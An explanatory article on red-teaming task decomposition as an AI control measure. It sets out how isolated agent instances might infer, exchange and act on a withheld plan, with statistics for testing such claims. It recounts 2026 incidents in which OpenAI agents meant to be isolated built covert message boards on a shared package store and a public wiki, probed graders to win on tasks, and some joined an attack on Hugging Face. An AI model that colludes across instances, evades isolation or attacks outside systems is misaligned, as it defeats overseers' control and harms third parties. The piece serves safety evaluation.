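# Red-Teaming Task Decompositions: Testing Whether a Capable AI Agent Can Reassemble a Plan Split Across Isolated Runs

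## What splitting a task is meant to hide from an AI agent

Task decomposition means splitting a job into smaller subtasks and giving them to separate runs of an AI agent. Developers adopted it mostly because it can make agents faster or more reliable, but it may also help with safety. The hope is that an agent that might misuse the plan never gets hold of it, because each run receives only a fragment of the job. Testers red-team a decomposition by assuming that the agent is trying to reassemble the plan and finding out how far it could get. The risk became real in 2026, when agents that their developers believed to be isolated found each other.

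### Agents, scaffolds and contexts

A language model only turns text into more text, but it becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. In the usual loop, as *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model reasons about where the task stands, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has finished or cannot go on. The software that gives the model tasks, tools, memory and limits is the agent scaffold (engineers often say "harness"). *SemaClaw* cites experiments by the software company LangChain in which changing only the scaffold raised the share of command-line tasks a model completed from 52.8% to 66.5%.

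An agent's context is everything it can draw on at a given step, including its instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and anything the scaffold has fetched from memory. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally defines a context γ as a list of numbers that fully specifies the agent's computational history, and a policy π as the strategy that picks the next action, π(γ). The context begins as the input x and grows by one output o at each step, so after step j it is γ = [x, o₀, …, oⱼ].

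The notation separates two ways of changing what an agent does. Training changes π, while splitting a task changes γ and leaves π the same. Splitting therefore cannot remove anything the model learned in training, because that knowledge is in π and is present in every run.

An instance is one run of the agent with its own context. Two instances of the same model share a policy, but neither can read the other's context unless something carries the text across. The orchestrator is the part of the scaffold that splits the job and hands out subtasks, and it can be an ordinary program or a model that the operator trusts. The executor is the capable agent that carries out the subtasks, and it serves as the adversary in testing. Context isolation means giving each instance only what its subtask needs and no way to exchange information with other instances.

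### What current scaffolds pass along

An orchestrator can be a model, a program, or a combination of the two. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model itself can delegate subtasks and collect the results, or a script "holds the plan" instead. In SemaClaw, a model drafts a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and a fixed scheduler then runs it.

A new instance's starting context varies much more, and it determines whether a split hides anything. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a strict arrangement in which a central orchestrator calls several specialist agents. Each call creates a fresh state whose only user message is the string the orchestrator wrote. The specialist sees the original task, the orchestrator's reasoning and the other specialists' outputs only if the orchestrator includes them in that string. The framework itself enforces this,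 so it does not depend on any agent following an instruction.

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loosely isolated system for long everyday requests, such as researching a topic and then editing a slide deck. It cuts a request into at most six subtasks and runs them in order. Later subtasks inherit the earlier answers and result files but not the full logs. Every subtask prompt also contains the whole original request, with a note that it is there for reference only. The subtasks share one file workspace on an unprotected host machine, and in the main experiment the same model drafted the plan and executed the subtasks. This kind of split keeps the model's attention on one step at a time without keeping any of the task secret from it.

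Claude Code only partly isolates its subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as an isolated instance with its own context window that returns only its result. Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, describes the prompt string as the only channel from parent to subagent. But Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists other material that most subagents load at startup, including the project's standing instructions, shared memory files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. Since version 2.1.206, a subagent that has the messaging tool also receives a roster of the other named agents in the session and can write to any of them. One type of subagent, the fork, inherits the entire conversation.

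Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, an experimental feature in which teammates have separate contexts but message each other directly and usually share a task list. Once a user switches the feature on, an ordinary subagent can start as a teammate if Claude gives it a name, so a team can form without anyone asking for one. An operator who checked the isolation of subagents before the feature was switched on would then be relying on a system that the check didn't cover.

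The developers of these products split work for performance, so none of this is a defect. Anthropic found that multi-agent systems do best on work that can run in parallel or that exceeds a single context window. Software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that its research system, which uses a lead agent with subagents, outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. That figure comes from an internal test of models from 2025, so it is of little use to outsiders.

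Later measurements are less favorable to splitting. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) annotated 166 office-type tasks and judged a single agent efficient enough for 77 of them. Delegation generally raised costs. It helped most of the open models they tried, but made the closed models both more expensive and worse. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting alone raised their score from 0.771 to 0.804 over 104 tasks, but added about ten minutes per task and 60% more tool calls. Leaving the task whole and adding a final check gave the same score and took only two extra minutes. Someone who cares only about output quality may therefore have little reason to split tasks, and these studies did not measure whether splitting provides secrecy.

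### Withholding a context instead of retraining a model

Suppose a model has learned an unwanted drive during training, such as pursuing its score by any route, including routes its developers would forbid if they thought of them. The drive is part of π, but it influences behavior only in contexts where the model can detect that there is a score and has some idea of how its work affects that score. An operator who still wants to use the model can try to train the drive out, or can split the work so that no instance encounters such a context.

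An operator may have several reasons to work on the scaffold instead of retraining the model. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that developers cannot install safe action in a model's weights. They say that training a model to refuse unsafe requests teaches it surface patterns and cripples agents on long tasks before any threat has appeared. This gives the operator a motive for working on the scaffold, but it doesn't prove that the scaffold will do better, because their argument concerns agents that exceed the authority a user gave them, which is a different fault from a learned drive. Retraining also takes time and money, and an operator who rents a model from another company may have no access to its weights.

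The hidden plan is the set of facts about the whole job that the split is meant to keep from the executor. Often the operator needs to protect only one fact, and the executor can know the rest without harm.

The obvious weakness of this strategy is that it leaves the drive in place. If an instance gets the missing context another way, the operator is back with the original model, and perhaps supervises it less than before because they trusted the split. Isolation can also cause problems when nobody is hostile. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes a marketing agent that breaks a confidentiality rule about a project called Titan because only the research department's agent has the information that Titan is confidential. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that an agent that sees only fragments may fail to recognise a harmful job that it would have refused if it had seen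 the whole. Designers therefore have to be quite selective about what they withhold, so that an executor does not know how a test is graded but still knows which data are private.

### Inferring, exchanging and acting

Reassembly means recovering the hidden plan from the subtasks. It can lead to harm only if the executor has some combination of three abilities, and a test that doesn't distinguish between them will be hard to interpret.

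One way an instance can learn the plan, or part of it, is by inferring it from its own subtask. Subtasks reveal more than intended. For example, the column headings of an empty table show much about what will go into it, and a model trained on thousands of similar documents can fill in much of what is missing. Even perfect isolation doesn't prevent this, because inference requires no contact with other instances.

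Instances that cannot infer the plan alone may be able to exchange their pieces of it. To do so they need a channel, which is any way for one instance to leave information for another, whether or not the designers intended it. Some channels are obvious, such as a shared artifact, which is a file, note, summary or code change that one instance makes and another reads. Most useful multi-step work depends on shared artifacts. The sender needs little skill, because it can copy a subtask word for word. The harder part is getting the copy to an instance that will notice it and know what it is for.

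The executor must also be able to act on what it learns. An instance that learns the plan after delivering its last file, or that has only read access to the relevant files, can't act on the plan unless it can tell another instance that can.

An agent can do harm only if it can act and can also infer the plan, exchange information with other runs, or both. If testers look only for misconduct at the end, they will pass a split that has already failed when the executor knew the plan but had no chance to act on it that day. Looking only at what the executor knows will lead them to reject some splits in which that knowledge was useless. Testers can easily avoid both mistakes by recording the three abilities separately.

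### Why testers treat the executor as hostile

A control-style evaluation tests the safeguards around a model. Designers fix the rules, including how the job is split, what each instance sees, which tools it has and what counts as success. A red team then plays the executor as if it were hostile, and tries to recover and use the hidden plan while knowing, keeping and doing only what the rules allow.

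Evaluators can treat a model as if it were hostile without believing that it is, just as operating system designers guard against malicious programs without believing that most programs are malicious. An operating system keeps ordinary programs away from its core resources without first checking whether a given program has been compromised. *Parallax* (2026) draws on this tradition and argues that protections for AI agents should also hold whatever the state of the component that does the reasoning. A rule that works only while the agent is willing to follow it does not meet this standard.

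The operator's limited understanding of the model is a second reason to assume a hostile player. The operator adopted the split because the model's drive was worrying and poorly understood. Testing the split only against behaviour the model has shown so far would assume that the operator understands the drive after all. If a determined red team with the same access and at least the model's skill cannot recover the plan, the model probably cannot either, whatever it is inclined to do. This inference depends heavily on the red team's skill, and human testers will not always be as skilled as the model.

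The assumption also covers agents that mean no harm. A conscientious agent that writes long handover notes to help the next worker can pass as much information between instances as a scheming agent can.

When a red team recovers the plan, the designers learn that the split leaks, but not whether the model would have tried to recover the plan. Because the test assumes the worst case, a split can fail it even if it would have caused no trouble in practice. Designers who act on that result may add isolation they did not need.

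### An invented example: a test prepared in twelve pieces

A company wants to test a new model and uses an existing agent, the executor, to prepare the test. It suspects that the executor has a drive to raise any score connected with its work. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, holds the full plan. It divides the preparation into twelve subtasks and gives three to each of four instances of the executor.

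The hidden plan is the grading rule. The company decides whether partly correct answers earn partial credit, whether wrong answers lose points, and whether presentation counts. These three yes-or-no choices give eight possible rules. The executor knows all eight and has no reason to favour any of them.

Four of the twelve subtasks contain information about the rule. In one, an instance lays out the results table, whose format shows whether an answer can earn a fraction of a point. In another, an instance writes the template for the final summary, which shows whether wrong answers reduce the total. The third is to tidy a sheet of sample answers that graders have marked with letter codes, and the fourth is to proofread the legend that explains the codes. Together, the sheet and the legend show whether presentation counts. Neither shows this alone, because the sheet's codes can't be understood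 without the legend, and the legend includes many codes that this test does not use. The other eight subtasks, such as choosing questions, removing duplicates and checking facts, contain no information about the rule.

All four pieces together identify the rule, while any three leave two possible rules. Each instance has only three subtasks, so none can hold all four pieces, and even the worst possible allocation leaves the best-placed instance with a coin toss between two rules. At least two instances have to exchange information to be certain of the rule. The exchange can be small, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish the eight possible rules, and an instance that already holds three pieces is missing only one of those answers.

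An executor with this drive could use the rule. For example, if wrong answers lose no points, it could fill the test with multiple-choice questions, where guessing would inflate the new model's score. Only an instance that chooses or edits questions can do this directly. An instance that works out the rule while laying out the results table can't use it unless it can communicate with one that does.

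An executor that has recovered nothing will still guess the right rule one time in eight (12.5%). Any claim that the red team has reassembled the plan has to account for that baseline.

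## What happened in 2026 when agents meant to be isolated found each other

In May 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI left a note on a shared server asking other agents for a file. OpenAI had meant the agent to work alone and had given it no way to talk to others. By mid-July about 1,200 agents had traded messages on that kind of server, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over roughly the same months, other agents turned an old German wiki into a message board. Nobody had split a task among these agents to hide a plan from them, but both cases show that supposedly separate instances can make contact and that people may be slow to understand what they are seeing.

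### A package store that the sandboxes shared

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that limit what an agent's actions can affect. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most settings and turns on collaboration tools only for some tasks. Many tasks require an agent to install software, so OpenAI hosted a package store, a server from which agents could install what they needed without contacting public sources directly.

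Many agents logged in to the store with the same credential and could leave files there as well as fetch packages. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that the store does not keep its users' activity separate. An agent could therefore see others fetching packages before any of them had tried to send a message.

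### From the first note to the clean-up

The earliest file OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the store dates from 20 April. The first message came on 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, and left a note asking for it. Its recorded reasoning suggests it did not expect this to work. The next day, other agents exploring the store found such notes and began adding their own. According to OpenAI, they did not exploit a security flaw to do this, because the shared credential was enough.

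On 26 May, agents used information from the board to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI observed an agent using the board. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service. Over the next two days OpenAI's responders found that someone had gained administrator access. In that time the responders also removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and replaced the store with a fresh copy. Tests resumed on 7 July.

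The rebuild erased the notes as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or recognize the significance of the agents' communication, although colleagues had come across the board in May and again in June. The repairs dealt with a break-in to one server, but the sandboxes still shared a store that agents could write to.

By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, about 20 hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents were exchanging messages again on a new board. Later that evening, an agent that did not know about this board set up another, using only the permissions it needed to install packages. The second board soon carried most of the traffic. Since two agents had found different ways to set up a board within hours, blocking either method would probably have gained OpenAI little time. The clean-up also did not undo whatever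 the main model had learned while training alongside the earlier board.

### From 53 agents to 1,200

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

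OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so at most about 6% (1,200 of 20,000) used the main board. A trial with a few dozen instances might have recorded no contact, and the testers would have concluded that the sandboxes were sealed. But after one agent had posted a request for help, the others could find the board just by looking in the same place. Agents on the board also tended to drop their own work for the group's. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

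The notes were short and cryptic, and Wijk and colleagues thought an outsider would struggle to understand the first one, but other agents often seemed to grasp such messages immediately. The investigators suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already share much of the context that a note leaves out. Copies of one model may therefore find it fairly easy to understand a subtask that another copy passes on.

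Agents also passed their work to successors. About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and much more of its budget left. The founder sent over its notes, and the new agent continued the research and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents near the end of their runs left behind programs to report on how the grading worked. These reports could help only other agents, and they put the sender's own score at risk. Designers therefore can't assume that an instance with nothing to gain from sharing will keep quiet.

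### Impossible tasks and long runs

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

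ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. The share of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved was smaller. The two figures may be compatible, because an agent can sometimes get the right string by a forbidden route.

Participation also rose with reasoning effort, which is roughly how much text an agent may generate while working on a problem. OpenAI gave some agents far larger limits than its customers can get. Long runs may make an agent more willing to break rules or just give it more time to find the board by chance, and OpenAI's comparison does not separate the two. Either way, a tester who saves money by using easy subtasks and short runs will probably see less contact between agents than the real job would produce.

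OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that they carried this habit over to settings where the tool was missing. Often one agent left a note as a memory aid or to test a system, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. A retrospective review of one run can't establish the cause, but it suggests that a model trained for teamwork may be harder to isolate than one that is not.

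These agents ran without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the scaffold and instructions of its coding product could cut the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. However, the company measured break-ins, not message-passing. The improvement also depends at least partly on the agent's willingness to follow instructions, which a hostile executor would lack.

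### What the agents got wrong about the grader

These agents did not know how OpenAI would grade them, just as the executor in the twelve-piece example does not know the grading rule. Within hours of opening the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its secret strings, which gave them a correct answer to any task. But they did not trust those answers, because they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the grader would also check how an agent had obtained its string. OpenAI's version did not check this, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the strings. Instead, the agents spent days trying to understand or fool the nonexistent check, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

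Despite all this discussion, the agents did not correct the mistake, apparently because none of them had the missing fact. Instances that exchange information can recover what one of them knows or can find out, but they can also spread an error. Testers should therefore check a red team's reconstruction against the real plan, even when the red team is confident and many instances agree.

### How reliable the figures are

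OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The account of the boards in May and early June therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements, as does the account of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who objects that groups like METR depend on OpenAI for access.

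The three investigators also had far too many transcripts to read. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

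Some of the figures are more reliable than others. A simple text search for agents that had used the main board returned 1,196 transcripts, and the message count comes from a copy of the board. But deciding whether an agent had joined the attack required interpreting its transcript, so the figure of 700 probably depends more on the AI's judgment. The 93% figure and the link with reasoning effort come only from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to confirm its claims. The main finding would hold even if these numbers were far off, because OpenAI agrees that many agents it had meant to isolate were working together.

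### A message board on a public wiki

In the other case, agents used a channel that OpenAI did not own, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki called DseWiki that anyone can edit. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found about 18,000 posts by agents, and Nolan puts the edits to DseWiki at more than 15,000. According to the researchers, the agents had timed research tasks and were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so they had good reason to store answers where others could find them.

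According to Willison, agents posted test edits on 11 May and began adding lists of links to DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator removed some of these on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. When agents noticed on 19 June that a moderator was deleting pages, they began making backup copies. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief flurry on 1 and 2 July.

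The Nightingale researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents on circumstantial evidence. About half the accounts had names mentioning OpenAI, which proves little on its own because anyone can choose a name. The researchers also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from internet addresses tied to the company. Reuters then reported that OpenAI officials had known about the matter for weeks.

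OpenAI confirmed the attribution on 5 September, writing that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" in a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and it promised a framework for reporting such incidents. It did not say when it had learned of the episode. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), it also did not immediately answer questions about why it had waited for the Reuters story to discuss the episode publicly.

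The wiki may have been one of many such sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on 10 September that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Much of this lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. According to Axios, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki at that point.

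The slow start is perhaps the most useful detail for a tester. Agents had been posting links on DseWiki for about three weeks before they began coordinating in large numbers. The package store also held at least one stray file for three weeks before any agent asked another for help. A test that ended during those weeks would have found a few odd files or lists of links, which a busy reviewer could easily have dismissed as clutter.

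### Whole tasks instead of fragments

In both cases, each agent had its own task, though some tasks were identical. The cases therefore provide evidence mostly about whether instances can exchange what they know, and little about how much of a plan an instance can infer from a fragment.

When an operator splits a job, an executor with ordinary subtasks may never look for help, whereas many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a strong reason to look. But instances that work on parts of one job usually have to read each other's files, so they start with the kind of contact that OpenAI's agents had to discover.

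OpenAI's agents also sent each other whole files, so limiting the channel's speed or capacity would have hampered them. Such limits would do almost nothing to protect the grading rule in the twelve-piece example, where a single yes-or-no answer can be enough to reveal it.

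## Stating the claim to be tested and how many trials it needs

"No instance sees the plan" is a design goal, but it is too vague to test because instances can also infer the plan or pool their pieces of it. A testable claim must specify the hidden plan, how many instances may pool what they know, how many runs the claim covers, and the highest chance of reassembly the operator will accept.

### The form of the claim

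The claim can be that the executor has at most a probability *p* of recovering the hidden plan *X* over *N* runs of the job, with up to *k* instances pooling their information.

*X* must have a fixed list of possible answers, or at least a scoring rule that two judges would apply the same way. In the twelve-piece example, *X* is one of eight grading rules. "How the company will test its model" would be too loose, because the executor already knows much of that from its legitimate work and the judges would argue about partial descriptions.

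The choice of *k* shows how much the operator relies on isolation. With *k* = 1, the claim concerns only what an instance can infer from its own subtasks. With *k* = 4, the claim is false from the start in this example, because the four instances together hold all the pieces. An operator who picks *k* = 2 assumes that no channel will ever join three instances, and after the events of 2026 that assumption needs a good reason.

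More runs give the executor more chances, but what it keeps from one run to the next can matter more. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task as a chain of steps that an agent must pass in order. Suppose there are four steps, and the agent fails all ten of its test attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results give 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the chain stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps each step it has passed, the limit falls to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in deployment than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test itself doesn't check.

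If the company uses one grading rule for a whole series of tests, an executor that keeps notes needs to find each missing piece only once. A claim about a split therefore has to state what carries over between runs.

The acceptable chance *p* cannot be lower than the chance of a lucky guess, which is 12.5% here. Testers should accept only one answer per trial. If each of the four instances could submit an independent guess, at least one would be right 41% of the time (1 − 0.875⁴) even without a leak.

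### What to measure

The simplest measure is how often the executor names the hidden plan. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), an attacker questions agents that each hold some of the facts. The attacker scores 1 if its final answer matches the secret and 0 otherwise.

This rate looks alarming whenever the answer is easy to guess, so testers should also report the advantage, which is the chance of a correct answer with the evidence minus the chance without it. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) traces this measure to the cryptographers Goldwasser and Micali. If an instance names the grading rule 50% of the time with the evidence and would name it 12.5% of the time without it, the advantage is 37.5 percentage points.

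Testers can't always calculate the baseline by counting the options. If the company had given partial credit in every test it had published, an executor could beat 12.5% from general knowledge, and the testers would wrongly blame the split. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) faced a similar problem in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, which deals with artificial records that imitate real people's data. They compare each attack with random guessing and with the same attack on a control set of records. The control attack shows how much of the attacker's success comes from general patterns. Testers of a split can make a control by removing the four revealing subtasks and still asking the red team to name the rule.

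The number of pieces recovered shows near misses. A red team that always finds three of the four pieces will name the right rule only about half the time, but a small change in who gets which subtask could give it the fourth. The count is a rough measure because some pieces rule out more than others. The results table and the summary template together cut eight possible rules to two, while the table and the sheet of letter codes, without its legend, leave four. Testers should therefore record which pieces the red team found as well as how many. Patil and colleagues also check whether the attacker got every intermediate fact right. An attacker that had all the facts and still answered wrongly failed at reasoning, and a better model might succeed with the same facts.

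Testers have to look at the finished work to measure success at acting on the plan. In the example, they could prepare the test many times under a rule that penalizes wrong answers and many times under one that doesn't. They would then compare the share of multiple-choice questions in the two sets. An executor that doesn't know the rule should produce about the same mix in both.

Finally, testers compare the quality and time of the split job with those of the same job left whole. One useful figure to report is the extra time per task, which Zheng and colleagues found to be ten minutes. Averaging the secrecy and quality scores, as Patil and colleagues do in one of their measures, would give 50% to a system that refused every request. Their stricter measure would give that system zero, because it counts a pair of cases only if the harmless request succeeds and the matching attack fails completely.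 For a split, the equivalent is the share of runs in which the executor did the job well and did not recover the plan.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Researchers often describe a leak by its mutual information, which is the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) gives the formula:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

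Here X is the secret and Y is what the adversary observes. H(X) is the uncertainty about X before the observation, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. With eight equally likely grading rules, the uncertainty is 3 bits. The results table leaves four possible rules, or 2 bits, so it leaks 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

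Neither the sheet of sample answers nor its legend leaks anything on its own, but together they leak 1 bit. A designer who checked each subtask separately and added up the leaks would miss that bit.

Mutual information is an average, so it is a poor guide when one success is enough to do harm. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that the measure suits a channel that people use many times, whereas an adversary may see only one output. Suppose one split always reveals one of the three yes-or-no answers, while another reveals the whole rule in one run out of three and nothing in the other two. Both leak 1 bit on average, but the executor names the rule 25% of the time under the first split and about 42% under the second.

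Issa and colleagues give a much starker example, which they credit to Smith. One leak reveals an entire 64-bit secret in one case out of eight, while another always reveals the first nine bits. The second leak is slightly worse when measured by mutual information (9 bits against about 8.2). But an adversary has at least one chance in eight of guessing the secret after the first leak, and only one in 36 quadrillion after the second.

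Estimating mutual information from real transcripts is also hard. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied chains of two to five agents. They trained a neural network to distinguish real pairs of output and secret from shuffled pairs, and used its performance to estimate leakage. For one model answering medical questions, the estimate rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. In another setting, the estimate had a correlation of −0.96 with how often attackers failed, so it was relevant to actual attacks. But these were small open models whose internal representations the researchers could read, and a poorly trained estimator may find less leakage than there is. Testers with a few hundred transcripts would probably do better to report success rates as the result, and use mutual information while designing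 the split to see which subtasks are dangerous together.

### One instance, two instances and the pooled reader

A pooled reader is a person or model that gets every subtask at once. It serves as a ceiling on reassembly because, as Issa and colleagues explain, processing an observation cannot add information about the secret. The instances therefore can't extract more from the subtasks than they contain. The pooled reader should know which fact the operator wants to hide and roughly how the pieces fit together. Patil and colleagues similarly gave their attacker a correct plan of attack, so that it would not fail just for lack of a strategy.

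Suppose the orchestrator randomly assigns the twelve subtasks, three to each instance, and testers run 200 trials of each arrangement. The measured rates below are invented. The best possible rates are a perfect reasoner's success rates, averaged over every set of subtasks it could receive.

| Who answers | Subtasks held | Best possible rate | Measured rate | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
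| A guesser with no evidence | 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | none |
| One instance | 3 | 20% | 18% | 5.5 points |
| Two pooled instances | 6 | 33% | 30% | 17.5 points |
| Pooled reader | 12 | 100% | 94% | 81.5 points |

The 5.5-point gap between guessing and one instance comes from inference alone. Better isolation would not remove it, though rewriting the revealing subtasks might. With 200 trials, the true rate for one instance could plausibly be between 13% and 24%, so this leak may be very small.

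Pooling two instances adds another 12 points, which is how much the executor would gain from a single working channel. Keeping the other two instances out of contact withholds the remaining 64 points, up to the pooled reader's score, so nearly all the secrecy in this split comes from isolation. If the pooled reader had scored only 20%, the executor would gain little from using channels, and the operator would have much less reason to worry about them.

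The pooled reader missed the rule in 6% of trials, even though the subtasks always contain enough information to identify it. In a real test, testers may not know the best possible rate, so a low score could mean either that the subtasks are safe or that the reader is weak. Trying several readers helps to tell these apart. The ceiling also applies only to information in the subtasks. An instance that finds the grading rule in a stray settings file can beat the pooled reader, and testers who see this should look for a leak outside the split.

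On average, a single instance can succeed at most 20% of the time, but in about 22% of deals some instance can narrow the rule to two possibilities. An operator who cares about the worst case should make the claim about the best-placed instance, not a typical one.

### What zero successes allow

Under the grading rule, a red team that only guessed would be right seven or eight times in 60 trials, and would miss every time with a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Testers who saw 60 misses should therefore suspect a fault in the test. A result of zero successes is useful when guessing has almost no chance of success, for example when the red team has to recover a long random string that testers planted in another instance (a marker test).

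If the true chance of success is *p*, then *n* independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. With zero successes in 60 trials, the upper bound is about 5%. The 95% refers to how often the method works. If the true rate were 5%, about one in twenty such 60-trial tests would still record no successes.

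Claiming a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 299, and *ANI-Gamut* (2026) calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to show that AI agents cause damage less than 1% of the time. Accepting lower confidence reduces the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 clean trials are enough to claim a rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

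Whether a test with no errors passes depends on the tolerance, which testers should set beforehand. In one experiment, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. This passed because the tolerance was 20%, but it would have failed at 10%.

If the agent succeeds once, a 1% claim needs about 475 trials instead of about 300. Testers who respond to a success by adding trials until the split passes will approve too many bad splits. *CORE-RL* recommends adding trials in stages while a pass is still feasible, which saves money. But Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that a rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calibration. Testers can safely add trials in stages if they fix the stopping rule in advance and adjust the bound to account for checking the results more than once.

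The bound also assumes that scorers notice every success, but the executor may recover the plan without saying so. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If scorers catch only half of all reassemblies, finding none in 300 trials supports a limit of 2% instead of 1%.

Even a true rate of 1% may be too high for an operator who runs the job often. A thousand jobs would produce about ten reassemblies, and almost certainly at least one. Keeping the chance of any reassembly in a thousand jobs below 1% requires a rate of about 0.001% per job, and showing that would take about 300,000 trials without a reassembly. Kaur argues that for events this rare, evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger tests. For a split plan, the operator might withhold one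 essential piece from every instance, so that even the pooled reader could not reassemble the plan.

A claim about the grading rule needs more trials than a claim about a planted string, because the testers have to distinguish a small leak from lucky guesses. If the red team scored exactly 12.5% over 300 trials, the upper bound would be about 3 points higher. Reducing that gap to 1 point would take about 3,000 trials.

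### Why a learning red team has run only one trial

All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one attempt does not affect the next. A red team that learns from its failures is not running independent trials. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial if each probe is based on the answers to earlier ones. To get a second trial, testers must start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Running 300 such trials, each a two-day campaign, would take 600 team-days.

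A team's failures can mislead testers. If the team improves with practice, its early failures are a poor guide to its later attempts. It may also get stuck on a wrong idea and fail a hundred times for the same reason, much as OpenAI's agents spent days trying to beat a check that didn't exist.

Automated trials can also depend on each other, especially if testers reuse the same jobs. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. If testers run 25 trials on each of 12 jobs and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 300 trials carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. If none succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as roughly 3.4%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model that handles the grouping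 directly.

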